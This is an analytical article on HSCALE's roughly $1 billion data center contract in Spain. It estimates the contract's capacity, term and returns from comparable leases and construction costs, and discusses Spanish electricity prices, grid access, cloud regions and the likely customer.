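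A campus among the largest under construction in Spain would be hard to hide, which counts against this explanation. It would need planning permission, a grid connection and a large workforce, and The Next Web found no planning or grid document that identified it. The records could be easy to miss if they are in the name of an obscure company like Conesite. HSCALE could also have bought a half-built project from another developer, but it has announced no such purchase in Spain, whereas it publicized completing its land purchase in Milan.

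## What the billion-dollar figures imply, judged by comparable contracts

Judging by what other cloud companies pay, HSCALE's $1 billion contract probably covers 40 to 75 MW of IT load if it runs for 10 to 15 years. The $1 billion of capex would build about 60 to 70 MW at recent European costs. Both ranges are estimates based on other companies' deals, whose terms are only partly public.

### How the rent works

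A cloud company that rents a data center pays for electrical capacity, not floor space. The landlord charges a monthly rent per kilowatt of IT load, and the tenant normally owes it whether or not its computers are running. At $130 per kilowatt per month, a 10 MW building brings in

10,000 kW × $130 × 12 months = $15.6 million a year.

Leases usually run for 10 to 20 years, and the rent often rises by a fixed percentage each year. In May 2026 Hut 8, a US cryptocurrency miner that is moving into data centers, signed a 15-year lease for 352 MW at its Beacon Point campus in Texas. Hut 8 (2026) put the total at $9.8 billion, which averages about $155 per kilowatt per month. Stockwatch (2026) gives a yearly increase of 3%, so the rent would start at about $125 and reach about $189 in the last year. The average therefore overstates the rent in the early years, when a developer owes the most.

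Tenants usually pay for electricity separately from rent. In a triple-net lease, like the one at Barstow, the tenant also pays the other running costs, so the landlord keeps almost all the rent. CleanSpark, another cryptocurrency miner, signed a 20-year lease in Georgia worth $6.6 billion and expects nearly all of it, about $330 million a year, to be operating income, according to The Energy Mag's *CleanSpark Signs $6.6B Data Center Lease, Puts Texas Portfolio Under Exclusivity* (2026).

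If HSCALE's $1 billion included electricity, much less of it would be rent. A 50 MW campus with a PUE of 1.2 would use about 526,000 megawatt-hours a year at full load. At €44 per megawatt-hour, the Spanish wholesale price that The Next Web reported for early 2026, that would cost €23 million a year, or about $27 million. Over 15 years the electricity would cost about $400 million, leaving $600 million for rent. The estimates below assume that the $1 billion is all rent.

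Many leases give the tenant options to extend. Hut 8's tenant has three, of five years each, and Hut 8 says the lease would be worth $25.1 billion if the tenant used them all. That larger figure is what results from letting the same 3% increase run for another 15 years:

$9.8 billion + ($9.8 billion × 1.03¹⁵) = $25.1 billion.

The tenant won't have to decide on the extensions until 2042 or later, according to The Next Web's *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease for the first phase*. Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) put the committed $9.8 billion in its headline and explained the options separately, which is the fairer way to report such a deal.

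Landlords usually face penalties if they deliver late or if the power fails. A contract signed in Michigan in June 2026, for example, provides for service credits (deductions from the customer's bill), penalties and termination. Hyperscale Data's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, also describes a $5 million upfront charge, which the landlord must return if it fails to substantially complete the fitting-out and the customer terminates the contract. HSCALE's customer probably has some remedy if HSCALE misses the 2027 date, but the company hasn't described any.

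The tenant's credit matters to lenders at least as much as the building does. *Hyperscaler Data Centers* (Messina, Moniri and colleagues, 2025) lists what lenders examine before financing construction: the tenant's creditworthiness, the expected cash flow from the lease, the tenant's rights to terminate, the developer's record and the construction contract. An ordinary property loan depends mainly on the property's value. A half-empty data center is hard to sell, but a long lease to Microsoft or Amazon is almost as good as a bond from the same company if the tenant can't easily terminate it.

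### Why tenants stay anonymous

Cloud companies rarely explain why they want secrecy, but the commercial reasons are fairly obvious. If the tenant and site are named, competitors learn where and when the company is adding capacity, and nearby landowners and power suppliers learn that a very rich buyer needs something from them. Security is another reason, and local opposition may be one too. The landlord has little incentive to object, particularly when, like HSCALE, it hopes for more contracts from the same customer.

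Lenders know more about these contracts than the public does. Messina and colleagues write that lenders typically expect a copy of the lease before they release any money. In Northern Virginia, the investment firm Blue Owl provided $975 million for a data center whose tenant the public knows only as an "investment-grade cloud service provider", according to w.media's *Newmark secures US$ 975 million for a data center project*. "Investment-grade" means that credit-rating agencies consider a default unlikely.

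Without the customer's name, outsiders can't judge how safe the rent is. "Cloud provider" can mean Google or a start-up that borrowed money to buy AI chips. Hut 8 at least describes its anonymous tenant as "high-investment-grade". HSCALE says nothing about its customer's credit, although "significant global cloud provider" would be an odd description of a start-up. Outsiders also can't check a headline figure against the contract, and the Michigan deal shows how badly an unchecked figure can mislead them.

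### Amsterdam, Texas and Michigan

In December 2025 Pure DC (2025) announced that one hyperscale customer was renting its entire planned campus at Westpoort, in Amsterdam's port. The campus will have three 85-meter towers, each with 26 MW of data halls, for a total of 78 MW. Pure DC is investing over €1 billion, which covers buying the site as well as developing it, according to ITPro's *Pure DC’s announces 'Europe’s largest standalone hyperscale data center lease' in Amsterdam*. It published no rent, term or contract value, so the deal is a guide to what data centers cost to build and not to what they rent for:

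€1 billion ÷ 78 MW = €12.8 million per megawatt.

The true figure is a little higher, because Pure DC said "over" €1 billion. Towers on a tight site in Amsterdam may also cost more than the two-story buildings HSCALE plans in Spain. Clifford Chance (2025), the law firm that advised the seller, describes the same campus as 100 MW, which seems to refer to its 100 MVA grid connection. Dividing by 100 MW would give €10 million per megawatt and understate the Amsterdam cost by more than a fifth.

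Project Clay, in Hunt County, Texas, is the closest match to HSCALE's contract in value and timing. Bacudo (2026), in *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease*, reported that an unnamed US AI cloud provider had agreed to rent the 60 MW site for 10 years for $1 billion. The developer, Giga Energy, began construction in July 2026 and expects the site to be ready in spring 2027. The average rent is

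$1 billion ÷ (60,000 kW × 120 months) = about $139 per kilowatt per month.

Giga's 60 MW may be IT load or total power. If it is total power and the PUE is 1.2, the computers get 50 MW and the rent is $167 per kilowatt of IT load per month, rather than $139. A much bigger lease gives the lower figure some support. Data Center Frontier's *300 MW Hyperscaler Lease Validates Applied Digital’s AI Infrastructure Financing Model* reports that Applied Digital, a US developer, leased 300 MW of IT load to an unnamed investment-grade hyperscaler for 15 years and about $7.5 billion, which also works out at $139.

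The Michigan contract is a warning about headlines. Hyperscale Data, a US company with no known connection to HSCALE, agreed in June 2026 to provide 20 MW at Dowagiac in two equal phases. The initial term is 10 years and the customer may extend it twice, by five years each time. Hyperscale Data put the value at about $1.2 billion, but its filing makes clear that this assumes both extensions. Over the full 20 years the average is

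$1.2 billion ÷ (20,000 kW × 240 months) = $250 per kilowatt per month.

Hyperscale Data doesn't give the value of the first 10 years alone. It is about $600 million if the fee stays flat, and closer to $510 million if the fee rises 3% a year, as at Beacon Point. So the firm commitment is probably half the headline figure or less. The filing also mentions a total of $3 billion, which depends on the customer taking another 32 MW. The customer has only a right of first offer on that capacity, meaning that Hyperscale Data must offer it to this customer first if it becomes available.

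A company update that Benzinga (2026) carried in July omitted the extensions, describing "a 10-year master services agreement" valued at about $1.2 billion. A reader who took that at face value would calculate a rent of $500 per kilowatt per month, more than three times Project Clay's. Even $250 is high enough to suggest that the fee covers more than space and cooling. The contract is for "colocation and related data center services", some of which may be expensive.

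HSCALE's announcement would read the same if the company had counted its contract this way. The customer's firm commitment might then be only about $500 million, enough to lease 30 MW for 10 years at Project Clay's rent.

### What $1 billion would rent

At $139 a month, a kilowatt costs about $1,667 a year and a megawatt about $1.67 million. HSCALE's contract would therefore pay for

$1 billion ÷ $1.67 million = 600 megawatt-years,

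which could be 60 MW for 10 years, 40 MW for 15 or 30 MW for 20.

Comparisons with other American contracts give widely varying results. Two more contracts to compare are the Barstow lease that Davis Polk worked on and a lease in Carson County, Texas, between the developer Fermi America and TensorWave, an AI cloud company. Foley & Lardner's *Foley Advises TensorWave in $6.5 Billion AI Data Center Lease* reports 222 MW of total facility power and about $6.5 billion over 15 years for the TensorWave lease.

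| Landlord | Capacity | Term | Value | Average rent per kW per month | What $1 billion would rent for 10 years | For 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionic Digital (Barstow) | 234 MW | 10 years | $2 billion | $71 | 117 MW | 78 MW |
| Giga Energy (Project Clay) | 60 MW | 10 years | $1 billion | $139 | 60 MW | 40 MW |
| Applied Digital | 300 MW | 15 years | $7.5 billion | $139 | 60 MW | 40 MW |
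| Hut 8 (Beacon Point) | 352 MW | 15 years | $9.8 billion | $155 | 54 MW | 36 MW |
| Fermi America | 222 MW | 15 years | $6.5 billion | $163 | 51 MW | 34 MW |
| Hyperscale Data | 20 MW | 20 years, with extensions | $1.2 billion | $250 | 33 MW | 22 MW |

The Barstow rent is about half of the next lowest. Ionic is a cryptocurrency miner with an existing site, and its tenant may be paying for much of the conversion, but this is a guess. The Michigan fee is just as unusually high. The four prices in between are fairly close together. At those prices, HSCALE's contract would cover 51 to 60 MW over 10 years or 34 to 40 MW over 15.

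All of these are American rents, and there is no directly comparable European one to set against them. Pure DC didn't publish its Amsterdam rent, and brokers' surveys mostly cover much smaller blocks of space. The best available check is to estimate what a European developer would need to charge. If Pure DC wanted rent equal to 9% of its building cost each year, like the imaginary campus described earlier, it would need

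€12.8 million × 9% = €1.15 million per megawatt per year,

or about €96 per kilowatt per month. In dollars that is roughly $112, a fifth less than at Project Clay. The $1 billion would then pay for about 74 MW over 10 years, 50 MW over 15 or 37 MW over 20. A developer content with 8% could charge about $99, and one that wanted 10% would need about $124.

The European rent could plausibly be lower than the American one. Giga's tenant is an AI cloud company that wants capacity quickly, and Giga promises to build in less than half the usual time, which should be worth a premium. A big cloud provider that borrows cheaply and may lease more capacity later can bargain harder. But the electricity shortage in Europe's main data center cities also strengthens landlords' bargaining position, so the European rent could be as high as the American one.

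### What $1 billion would build

The nearest Spanish guide to building costs is a project at Algete, north of Madrid. AVAIO Digital (2025), the US developer behind it, announced a €650 million investment in a 64 MW campus with power from 2028. Data Centre Magazine's *AVAIO to Build a 64MW AI-Ready Data Centre Campus in Madrid* converted the sum to $760 million. This gives

€650 million ÷ 64 MW = €10.2 million per megawatt.

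HSCALE's capital expenditure of about $1 billion is roughly €860 million. That would pay for about 67 MW at the Amsterdam cost per megawatt, or about 85 MW at the Algete cost.

The gap between 67 and 85 MW arises mostly because the two projects measure capacity differently. Pure DC's 78 MW is the capacity of its data halls, while AVAIO's 64 MW is grid power, made up of an initial 8 MW plus 56.3 MW from the electricity company Iberdrola. At a PUE of 1.2, 64 MW of grid power can support about 53 MW of IT load. The Algete project would then cost €12.2 million per megawatt of IT load, and HSCALE's budget would pay for about 70 MW there, close to the Amsterdam result.

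Other Spanish announcements have the same problem. EDGNEX, a developer owned by Dubai's DAMAC Group, planned to spend €400 million on its first 40 MW in Madrid, according to Digitalisation World's *EDGNEX Data Centers by DAMAC invests in Spain*. Apto plans to invest up to €2 billion in 240 MW at Fuenlabrada, southwest of Madrid, according to Construction Digital's *How Apto is Hyperscaling Data Centre Campus*. Madrid Sur, the Echelon and Iberdrola campus, has 144 MW of IT load on a 230 MW connection, and DLA Piper puts the initial investment at €2 billion.

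| Project | Investment | Announced capacity | Cost per MW | What €860 million would build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apto, Fuenlabrada | Up to €2 billion | 240 MW, basis unclear | €8.3 million | 103 MW |
| EDGNEX, Madrid | €400 million | 40 MW, basis unclear | €10.0 million | 86 MW |
| AVAIO, Algete | €650 million | 64 MW of grid power | €10.2 million | 85 MW |
| Pure DC, Amsterdam | Over €1 billion | 78 MW of IT load | €12.8 million | 67 MW |
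| Ark, Barcelona | Over €600 million | Up to 45 MW of IT load | €13.3 million | 65 MW |
| Madrid Sur | €2 billion | 144 MW of IT load | €13.9 million | 62 MW |

The three projects that state their IT load cost between €12.8 million and €13.9 million per megawatt. For the three cheaper projects, the megawatt figure is either grid power or not clearly defined. Madrid Sur's cost would also fall to €8.7 million per megawatt if it were divided by the capacity of the grid connection instead of the IT load. HSCALE's Milan budget comes to about €12 million per megawatt of IT load. At that rate, the Spanish contract would pay for 72 MW. The Spanish project therefore most likely has 60 to 70 MW of IT load, and 85 MW is better understood as the size of its power supply.

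None of these sums is an audited cost. Developers announce round numbers years before they finish, and the totals may include land for later phases or leave out equipment that the tenant supplies. HSCALE's "approximately US$1 billion" could easily mean $900 million, which would build 10% less.

### Which campus the numbers favor

The rent weakly suggests that the contract is for Barcelona. The $1 billion would pay for all 50 MW of BCN1 for 12 years at Project Clay's rent, or for about 15 years at the estimated European rent, and both are ordinary lengths for such a lease. Renting all 192 MW at MAD1 would use up the money in three to four years, which is too short for a long-term agreement. But the customer could be renting only part of the Madrid campus, where one of the four buildings would hold 48 MW, almost as much as all of BCN1.

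The capex points to something bigger than BCN1's published plan. Spending €860 million on 50 MW would cost

€860 million ÷ 50 MW = €17.2 million per megawatt,

almost a quarter more than at Madrid Sur, the most expensive project in the table. In Madrid, a 48 MW building at the Amsterdam cost would take about €615 million, and the remaining €245 million could go toward a substation and groundwork for the other three. This fits MAD1 reasonably well. It also fits a third campus that HSCALE hasn't published.

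The billion-dollar figures could still fit BCN1. Its grid connection could support about 63 MW, and HSCALE's predecessor once planned 60 MW there. At 60 MW, the cost falls to €14.3 million per megawatt, only slightly above the range for the other projects. HSCALE may have enlarged the campus again for this customer, or the liquid cooling may be expensive. The figures are weak evidence either way, and they don't outweigh the reported construction at BCN1.

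The rent and capex estimates agree best if the contract runs for about 10 years. Over that term, $1 billion would rent 60 to 74 MW, and the capex would build 60 to 70 MW. Over 15 years, $1 billion would rent only 40 to 50 MW, so HSCALE would be building perhaps 20 MW that the contract doesn't pay for. That extra capacity could be a later phase for other customers, or space on which this customer has an option that HSCALE left out of the contract total.

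### The return on the building

If the $1 billion contract runs for 10 years, it would bring in $100 million a year, a gross annual return of 10% on $1 billion of capex. A 15-year contract would return 6.7% a year and a 20-year one 5%. These returns are before interest, taxes and any running costs HSCALE covers.

A 10% return would be respectable, but 6.7% would be poor. Project Clay's rent of $1.67 million per megawatt per year is about 11% of the Amsterdam building cost. American landlords may earn higher returns. The Energy Mag reported that CleanSpark expected to spend $10 million to $12 million per megawatt, and Project Clay's rent would be a 14% to 17% return on that cost. This estimate is rough because the rent and the cost come from different companies.

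The effect on a sale is larger. If buyers accept a 6% yield on a finished campus, as in the earlier example, they would pay

$100 million ÷ 0.06 = $1.67 billion

for the campus with a 10-year contract. With a 15-year contract the price falls to $1.11 billion, which leaves HSCALE a gain of about $110 million for years of work and a good deal of risk. With a 20-year contract the campus would sell for about $830 million, less than it cost. In practice buyers might accept a slightly lower yield on a longer lease, but probably not by enough to rescue the 20-year case.

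Bain is unlikely to have approved a project on those terms, so either the contract is fairly short, at around 10 years, or it covers only part of what the $1 billion builds. If it runs for 15 years and HSCALE wants a 9% annual return, the $67 million a year would support about $740 million of building. The other $260 million would have to earn its return from other tenants or later extensions. The estimate of 50 MW over 15 years came from the same reasoning, so this calculation isn't independent evidence for that size.

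A third possibility is that HSCALE accepted a thin return to win its first big cloud customer. The framework for further projects would make that more attractive, and a developer with 6 MW in operation has little bargaining power with one of the world's richest companies. The contract could also be worth more than $1 billion, since HSCALE's phrase was "over US$1 billion". At $1.3 billion over 15 years it would return 8.7%, although HSCALE would probably have announced the higher figure.

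### Borrowing against the lease

HSCALE will almost certainly borrow much of the money. Construction loans typically last three to five years, according to Messina and colleagues, and the developer replaces them with cheaper long-term debt once the building is finished and the tenant is paying. White & Case reported that Pure DC had secured a loan from Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation for the Amsterdam campus, which was already fully let, and another in Dublin. A signed contract doesn't always come with financing, though. Hyperscale Data (2026) announced in late October, four months after signing its customer, that it had hired the property firm Newmark to arrange long-term debt for its Michigan site.

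The length of HSCALE's contract affects how safely it can borrow. If HSCALE borrowed $700 million, or 70% of the capex, at 6% interest and repaid it in equal yearly payments over the contract, it would pay about $95 million a year on a 10-year contract, slightly less than the $100 million of annual rent. On a 15-year contract it would pay about $72 million a year, more than the $67 million of rent. A lender on the 15-year contract would have to rely on an extension, a new tenant or a sale to recover all of its money, unless HSCALE borrowed less or could use other rent to repay the loan.

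Refinancing is the other weak point. A three-to-five-year loan signed in 2026 would fall due between 2029 and 2031, well before the contract ended. If interest rates had risen by then, or lenders had become less willing to finance data centers, HSCALE's owners might have to put in more money, even with a tenant that always paid on time.

The Bank of England raised a similar concern on a global scale in late November 2026, warning that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the world's financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes stress in one part of the market more likely to spread to others.

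The usual argument is that leasing to a financially strong tenant is much safer than betting on AI demand. Microsoft, Google and Amazon earn most of their money from established businesses, and they would owe the rent even if their AI products disappointed. Landlords with weaker tenants sometimes get a stronger company to guarantee the rent. Hut 8 (2026) reported in July that investment-grade companies either rented or backed all 949 MW of its contracted capacity.

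This is a good answer to the fear that tenants will default during the lease, but it is less reassuring about what happens afterward. A tenant that has built too much can decline to extend, and would probably do so when other cloud companies were also cutting back. The answer also depends on whether the tenant can leave early, which is confidential in HSCALE's case. If the customer is one of the big three and can't terminate early, the rent is about as safe as corporate income gets, and most of the remaining risk is that HSCALE finishes the campus late or can't find a tenant for it in the late 2030s or early 2040s.

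## Why US cloud companies are taking capacity in Spain

When HSCALE announced its contract, Paul Berry-Selwood called Spain "a natural location for the next generation of AI and cloud services", citing scale, connectivity and access to renewable energy. The energy argument was strong in early 2026 but has weakened since, and most of the scale is still to come. He didn't mention the wait for grid power in Europe's older data center cities, which probably explains more of the demand than anything in Spain.

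### A small market with big forecasts

Spain had 439 MW of installed data center capacity at the end of 2025, 24% more than a year earlier. These figures come from the annual report that Pb7 Research prepared for Spain DC, the industry association. According to Tech Show Madrid's *Spain DC forecasts €66.9 billion in investment in data centers in Spain* (2026), the total covers commercial data centers but not the server rooms that companies run for themselves.

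Colliers' *Data Centers Iberian Region Snapshot* (2026) gives a lower figure of 360 MW in operation. Economía Digital's *Merlin y Data4 lideran el crecimiento de los centros de datos* (2026) gives a newer growth figure of 17%, but it includes Portugal, so it doesn't show that Spain's growth has slowed.

Spain DC's report says that capacity could reach 2,537 MW by 2030 if the current trend continues. That is wrong on the report's own numbers. Five more years of 24% growth would give

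439 MW × 1.24⁵ = about 1,290 MW,

or roughly half the forecast. Reaching 2,537 MW would take growth of 42% a year. Colliers lists 2,780 MW due by 2029, but this is a pipeline figure.

Madrid's regional government puts the region's share of national capacity at almost 55%, Aragón's at 30% and Catalonia's at 12%. That gives Catalonia between 43 and 53 MW, depending on which national total is right. HSCALE's 50 MW Barcelona campus, BCN1, would roughly double that.

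### The price of electricity

Wholesale electricity prices in the first four months of 2026 averaged about €44 per megawatt-hour in Spain, €96 in Germany, €103 in Britain and €127 in Italy, according to The Next Web. The earliest source found for all four figures is *Spain just became one of Europe's cheapest power markets*, a newsletter post by the energy analyst Jan Rosenow. They closely match the monthly prices in the *Monthly forward report* (2026) from LSEG, a financial data company, which average €44, €96, €102 and €128.

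The Next Web's comparison leaves out France, which matters because Paris is one of the older hubs. In the table, the 2025 prices and the French price for early 2026 come from LSEG's data, and the November prices come from ECOticias' *Precio de la luz hoy en Europa* (2026).

| Wholesale price per MWh | 2025 | January to April 2026 | 21 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | €65 | €44 | €148 |
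| France | €61 | €63 | Not listed |
| Germany | €89 | €96 | €188 |
| Britain | €94 | €103 | Not listed |
| Italy | €116 | €127 | €203 (north) |

Wholesale power was slightly cheaper in France than in Spain in 2025, and again in April and May 2026. Spain's low average for early 2026 is due in large part to February, when the price fell to €16. A cloud company would therefore have little reason to choose Madrid over Paris for its wholesale power prices.

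At early-2026 prices, a campus with 50 MW of computers and a PUE of 1.2, running at full load, would have paid about €27 million ($32 million) a year less for electricity in Spain than in Germany. That saving equals a third to a half of the yearly rent on HSCALE's contract if the contract runs for 10 to 15 years.

Spain's prices were low mainly because of wind and solar. In each hour, the most expensive power plant needed to meet demand sets the price for all plants, and in much of Europe that plant usually burns gas. Rosenow estimates that gas set the Spanish price in about 55% of hours in 2022 but only 9% in the first four months of 2026. *Renewables shield Spanish consumers from elevated gas prices* (2026), by the energy think tank Ember, also gives 9% for Spain, compared with 75% for Italy.

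Rosenow warns that this method probably understates the influence of gas. Owners of hydroelectric dams, for example, often won't sell for less than they could earn in an hour when gas sets the price, so gas can push up the price even when no gas plant is setting it directly.

Prices in autumn 2026 suggest that the warning was justified. Spain's wholesale price averaged €166.65 in October, nearly four times the early-2026 average and the highest for any month in four years, according to El Imparcial's *El precio de la electricidad despide su mes más caro*. Gas had become expensive across Europe, and Spain was still cheaper than its larger neighbors. Revista Ejecutivos' *La eólica contiene el precio de la luz en 167,89 euros* reported prices above €200 in Germany, France and Italy when Spain's was about €168. But Spain's discount against Germany shrank from 54% in early 2026 to 21% on 21 November,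 although a single Saturday is a small sample.

At October's price, electricity for the 50 MW campus would cost about €88 million a year instead of €23 million. Few large users would accept that risk. Data center operators in Spain increasingly sign long-term contracts with wind and solar farms, according to Tech Show Madrid. These contracts can fix the price for years.

The wholesale price is also only part of the bill. *El precio de la electricidad se duplica en un año en España* (Leal, 2026) gives a total price of €192 for October, about €25 above the wholesale average. Part of the difference pays for keeping the grid stable. *Decoupled how Spain cut the link between gas and power prices* (Rosslowe and Petrovich, 2025) reports that the grid operator has relied more on gas plants for this since the April 2025 blackout, which has been costly. Electricity companies and large industrial users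 put the cost of such services at €4.75 billion (Europa Press, *Eléctricas y gran industria cifran en 4.750 millones el coste*, 2026).

These extra costs may cancel Spain's advantage for some users. Spanish heavy industry pays 27% more for electricity than French industry and 21% more than German industry, according to *El legado de Sánchez; nuestra industria paga la electricidad un 27% más* (García-Juez, 2026). The article is not neutral, since its headline blames the prime minister. It attributes part of the gap to Spain's smaller compensation for carbon costs. That aid goes mainly to industries such as steel and aluminum, and a data center might not get it in Germany either, so the gap for HSCALE's customer is probably smaller. Nobody has published a comparison for data centers.

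### Renewable power and the grid

Renewables supplied more than half of Spain's electricity in 2025, according to The Next Web. Rosenow puts the shares at 22% solar, 20% wind and about 14% hydropower and bioenergy. LSEG estimates that in April 2026 Spain wasted 12% of its potential solar output and 17% of its potential wind output because the grid could not absorb the power or nobody would buy it. A data center that uses power around the clock is an attractive customer for wind and solar farms losing output this way.

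Spain's nuclear plants produce about a fifth of its electricity and are scheduled to close between 2027 and 2035, so most of the closures would fall within a 10-year lease starting in 2027. Unless other low-carbon plants replace them, Rosenow expects gas to set the electricity price more often again.

The 2025 blackout is an obvious worry for cloud companies. It cut power to nearly 60 million people across Spain and Portugal for most of a working day. An investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, pointed to poor voltage control, though several news outlets had immediately blamed renewables. Rosenow quotes ENTSO-E's chairman as saying that the fixes are already available. Data centers have backup generators for such outages, but running a large campus on diesel is expensive.

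### Cables and waiting times

Spain has good network connections by land and sea. fDi Intelligence, a publication about foreign investment, describes Aragón as well placed between the undersea cables that land at Bilbao and Barcelona and the dense fiber networks of Madrid. Structure Research's *Madrid + Barcelona DCAI Report 2026* (2026) attributes Barcelona's growth to new undersea cables and interest from "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

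Connectivity makes Spain a workable location, but the older hubs are at least as well connected. DLA Piper says in its notice on the Iberdrola and Echelon venture that more than 70% of data traffic to Europe passes through Spain. It gives no source, and the number is hard to believe when so many cables from the United States land in Britain, Ireland and France.

The older hubs lack available power. The Next Web reported that 63% of Europe's new capacity was going outside Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin because of waiting times rather than price, though it didn't say how long the waits were. In 2024, fDi Intelligence had already described shortages of land and electricity pushing cloud companies out of the same five cities. *Las tecnológicas estadounidenses elevan su apuesta por los centros de datos españoles* (Economía Digital, 2026), published 11 days after HSCALE's announcement,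 reported that AI growth and a lack of capacity in the United States were also pushing the big cloud companies to look for space in Spain.

But US cloud companies will face queues for grid connections in Spain too. Slaughter and May's *Grid connection*, a law firm's guide, calls limited grid capacity a major constraint on Spanish data centers. Tech Show Madrid reports that saturated networks in Madrid and Barcelona are slowing projects. Structure Research describes an unmanageable volume of power requests, many of them speculative, especially in Madrid. Spain has granted data centers more grid access than it expects them to need, but a cloud company that wants to open next year can't use a permit that someone else holds.

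This makes sites that already have power valuable in any country. HSCALE advertises power at BCN1 but is still applying for it at its Madrid campus, MAD1. The 2027 date suggests that the customer mainly wanted speed, so the power connection may have mattered more to it than being in Spain.

### Cloud regions and availability zones

A cloud region is a group of data centers that a provider sells as one location. A bank in Madrid that wants its data nearby, or has to keep it in Spain, picks the provider's Spanish region. A region normally has several availability zones, each with its own power, cooling and network connections.

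The zones have to be far enough apart that a single disaster won't hit more than one, but close enough to copy data between them quickly. Many databases save each change in two zones before confirming it to the user. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in fiber, so a round trip takes at least half a millisecond between zones 50 km apart, and at least 5 milliseconds between Madrid and Barcelona, which are about 500 km apart. These delays add up when a program makes hundreds of changes one after another. Providers therefore usually keep a region's zones within about 100 km of each other, so most of the capacity they later add to the region has to be in the same metropolitan area.

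Cloud providers can place some AI work where power is available because that work depends less on location. Training a model can run for weeks without a user waiting for an answer, and a chatbot takes long enough to reply that a few extra milliseconds of network delay make no difference.

### What the US providers already have in Spain

Amazon runs its Spanish cloud region from Aragón, in the northeast, where it has operated three campuses around Zaragoza since 2022. In 2024 it announced €15.7 billion of further investment over a decade. Six weeks later, Aragón's president said that Microsoft was putting €6.6 billion into a campus just outside Zaragoza. fDi Intelligence reported these sums at the time, and the companies may have changed their plans since. Neither company disclosed how many megawatts it would build. Colliers forecast in 2024 that Aragón would have 1,608 MW by 2030, about 15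 times the 108 MW it had then.

Microsoft, Google and Oracle also run cloud regions in Madrid. Structure Research credits the arrival of US cloud providers with driving that city's growth.

The Aragón projects show when a provider prefers to build for itself. Microsoft's site there covers 874,000 square meters, about 20 times the area of BCN1 and nearly five times that of MAD1. A company that expects to need hundreds of megawatts for decades, and can find cheap land with power, has little reason to pay a landlord's profit. Leasing makes more sense when a company needs tens of megawatts soon in a crowded city where developers already hold the connected plots. It also leaves more money for chips and lets the provider leave at the end of the term if demand is lower than expected. HSCALE's contract looks like a case for leasing, with an estimated 40 to 75 MW in a large metropolitan area and a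 first handover in 2027.

### Who the customer could be

No public source identifies HSCALE's customer. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all fit the description. A US neocloud such as CoreWeave is also possible but fits less well.

The locations of existing cloud regions narrow the list of possible customers only if the site is known. A campus near Madrid could extend the regions of Microsoft, Google or Oracle, but would be less useful to Amazon, whose region is nearly 300 km away, around Zaragoza. Barcelona is too far from both Madrid and Zaragoza to serve as an ordinary availability zone for any of the four companies, and none is known to have a region there. A provider renting BCN1 would have to be starting a new region or looking for AI capacity that can be located almost anywhere.

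This counts against Barcelona as the site, and Structure Research's account of the two cities also points toward Madrid for a big US provider. But the reported construction at BCN1 is stronger evidence for Barcelona. US companies also may not mind which Spanish city they use if, as Economía Digital reported, they are looking abroad for AI capacity they can't get at home. Barcelona remains a slightly better guess than Madrid.

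### Two rival projects

Iren, an Australian AI infrastructure company, plans a 300 MW campus at Badajoz, near the Portuguese border and more than 300 km from Madrid. It has a license for civil works and has secured grid power, and the first operations are due in 2028, according to Telecompaper's *Iren to build 300 MW data centre campus in Spain*. The 300 MW may refer to grid power rather than IT load, but even then the campus would be several times the size of BCN1.

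Badajoz is oddly far from Madrid for an availability zone of a Madrid region, but distance matters much less for AI work. Iren's choice of Badajoz suggests that some customers now value plentiful power more than being near a city. If many cloud companies come to share that preference, HSCALE's metropolitan sites will become somewhat less attractive. For now, HSCALE can offer its customer an earlier delivery date.

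The venture between Iberdrola and Echelon is a closer competitor to HSCALE. Echelon, owned by the US investment firm Starwood Capital, holds 80% and Iberdrola holds 20%. HSCALE has the same split, with 80% held by the investment firm Bain Capital and 20% by Aquila Group, a renewable energy specialist. Moreno Nieto, in a student thesis on Iberdrola, argues that the Echelon venture lets Iberdrola contribute grid access and clean power without learning to run data centers.

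The partners estimate that their first campus, Madrid Sur, due before 2030, will use 1 terawatt-hour of electricity a year, which averages

1,000,000 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 114 MW.

With 144 MW of IT load and a PUE of 1.2, the full site would draw about 173 MW, so the project's planners seem to expect the computers to run at about two-thirds of their maximum. DLA Piper says that an on-site solar plant and other clean energy from Iberdrola will cover the demand. The solar plant can supply only a small share unless it extends well beyond the campus, because covering all 160,000 square meters with panels would produce perhaps 30,000 MWh a year, or 3% of what the site needs.

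Madrid Sur's great advantage over MAD1, HSCALE's Madrid campus, is its guaranteed power connection. MAD1 is larger on paper and has an earlier published date, but a customer might reasonably place more trust in a later date with guaranteed power. BCN1 is much smaller than both but further along in construction.

### Jobs, water and power

Critics say data centers use a lot of land and power and create few permanent jobs. Jose Guilleuma, the data center director at Colliers, acknowledged to fDi Intelligence that after construction they create fewer long-term direct jobs than many people expect. But he said the jobs are highly skilled and that Amazon's and Microsoft's presence will attract other technology companies.

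The industry's job forecasts are much more optimistic, but they are inconsistent. Spain DC expects the whole sector to support 16,300 direct and indirect jobs, while Amazon expects its plans alone to support 17,500, including 6,800 in Aragón. The research firm IDC predicted that Microsoft's investment would add 2,100 technology jobs in Aragón and as many as 69,000 indirect jobs across Spain. The methods used to count indirect jobs must differ widely. Spain DC's forecast isn't large relative to the €66.9 billion of investment it projects by 2030, or about €4 million per job if both figures cover the same period.

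Water is a more local problem. Many data centers cool themselves by evaporating water, and Spain is often short of it. The government, explaining its draft decree on digital.gob.es (2026), says that sites above 1 MW have a relevant impact on land, water and the environment. The industry replies that it is introducing cooling systems that use no water. These systems generally need more electricity, though, especially in a Spanish summer. HSCALE hasn't said how much water the contracted campus will use.

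Data centers' electricity use in Spain rose 41.7% in twelve months, according to Economía Digital's *La guerra del relato de los centros de datos* (2026), although it is still small compared with that of other industries. If all 439 MW ran at full load with an average PUE of 1.3, they would draw about 570 MW, or 2% of Spain's average demand in May 2026. At the 2,537 MW that Spain DC forecasts, the share would be about 13%. That share is an upper limit, but it explains why the government is more worried than current use seems to justify.

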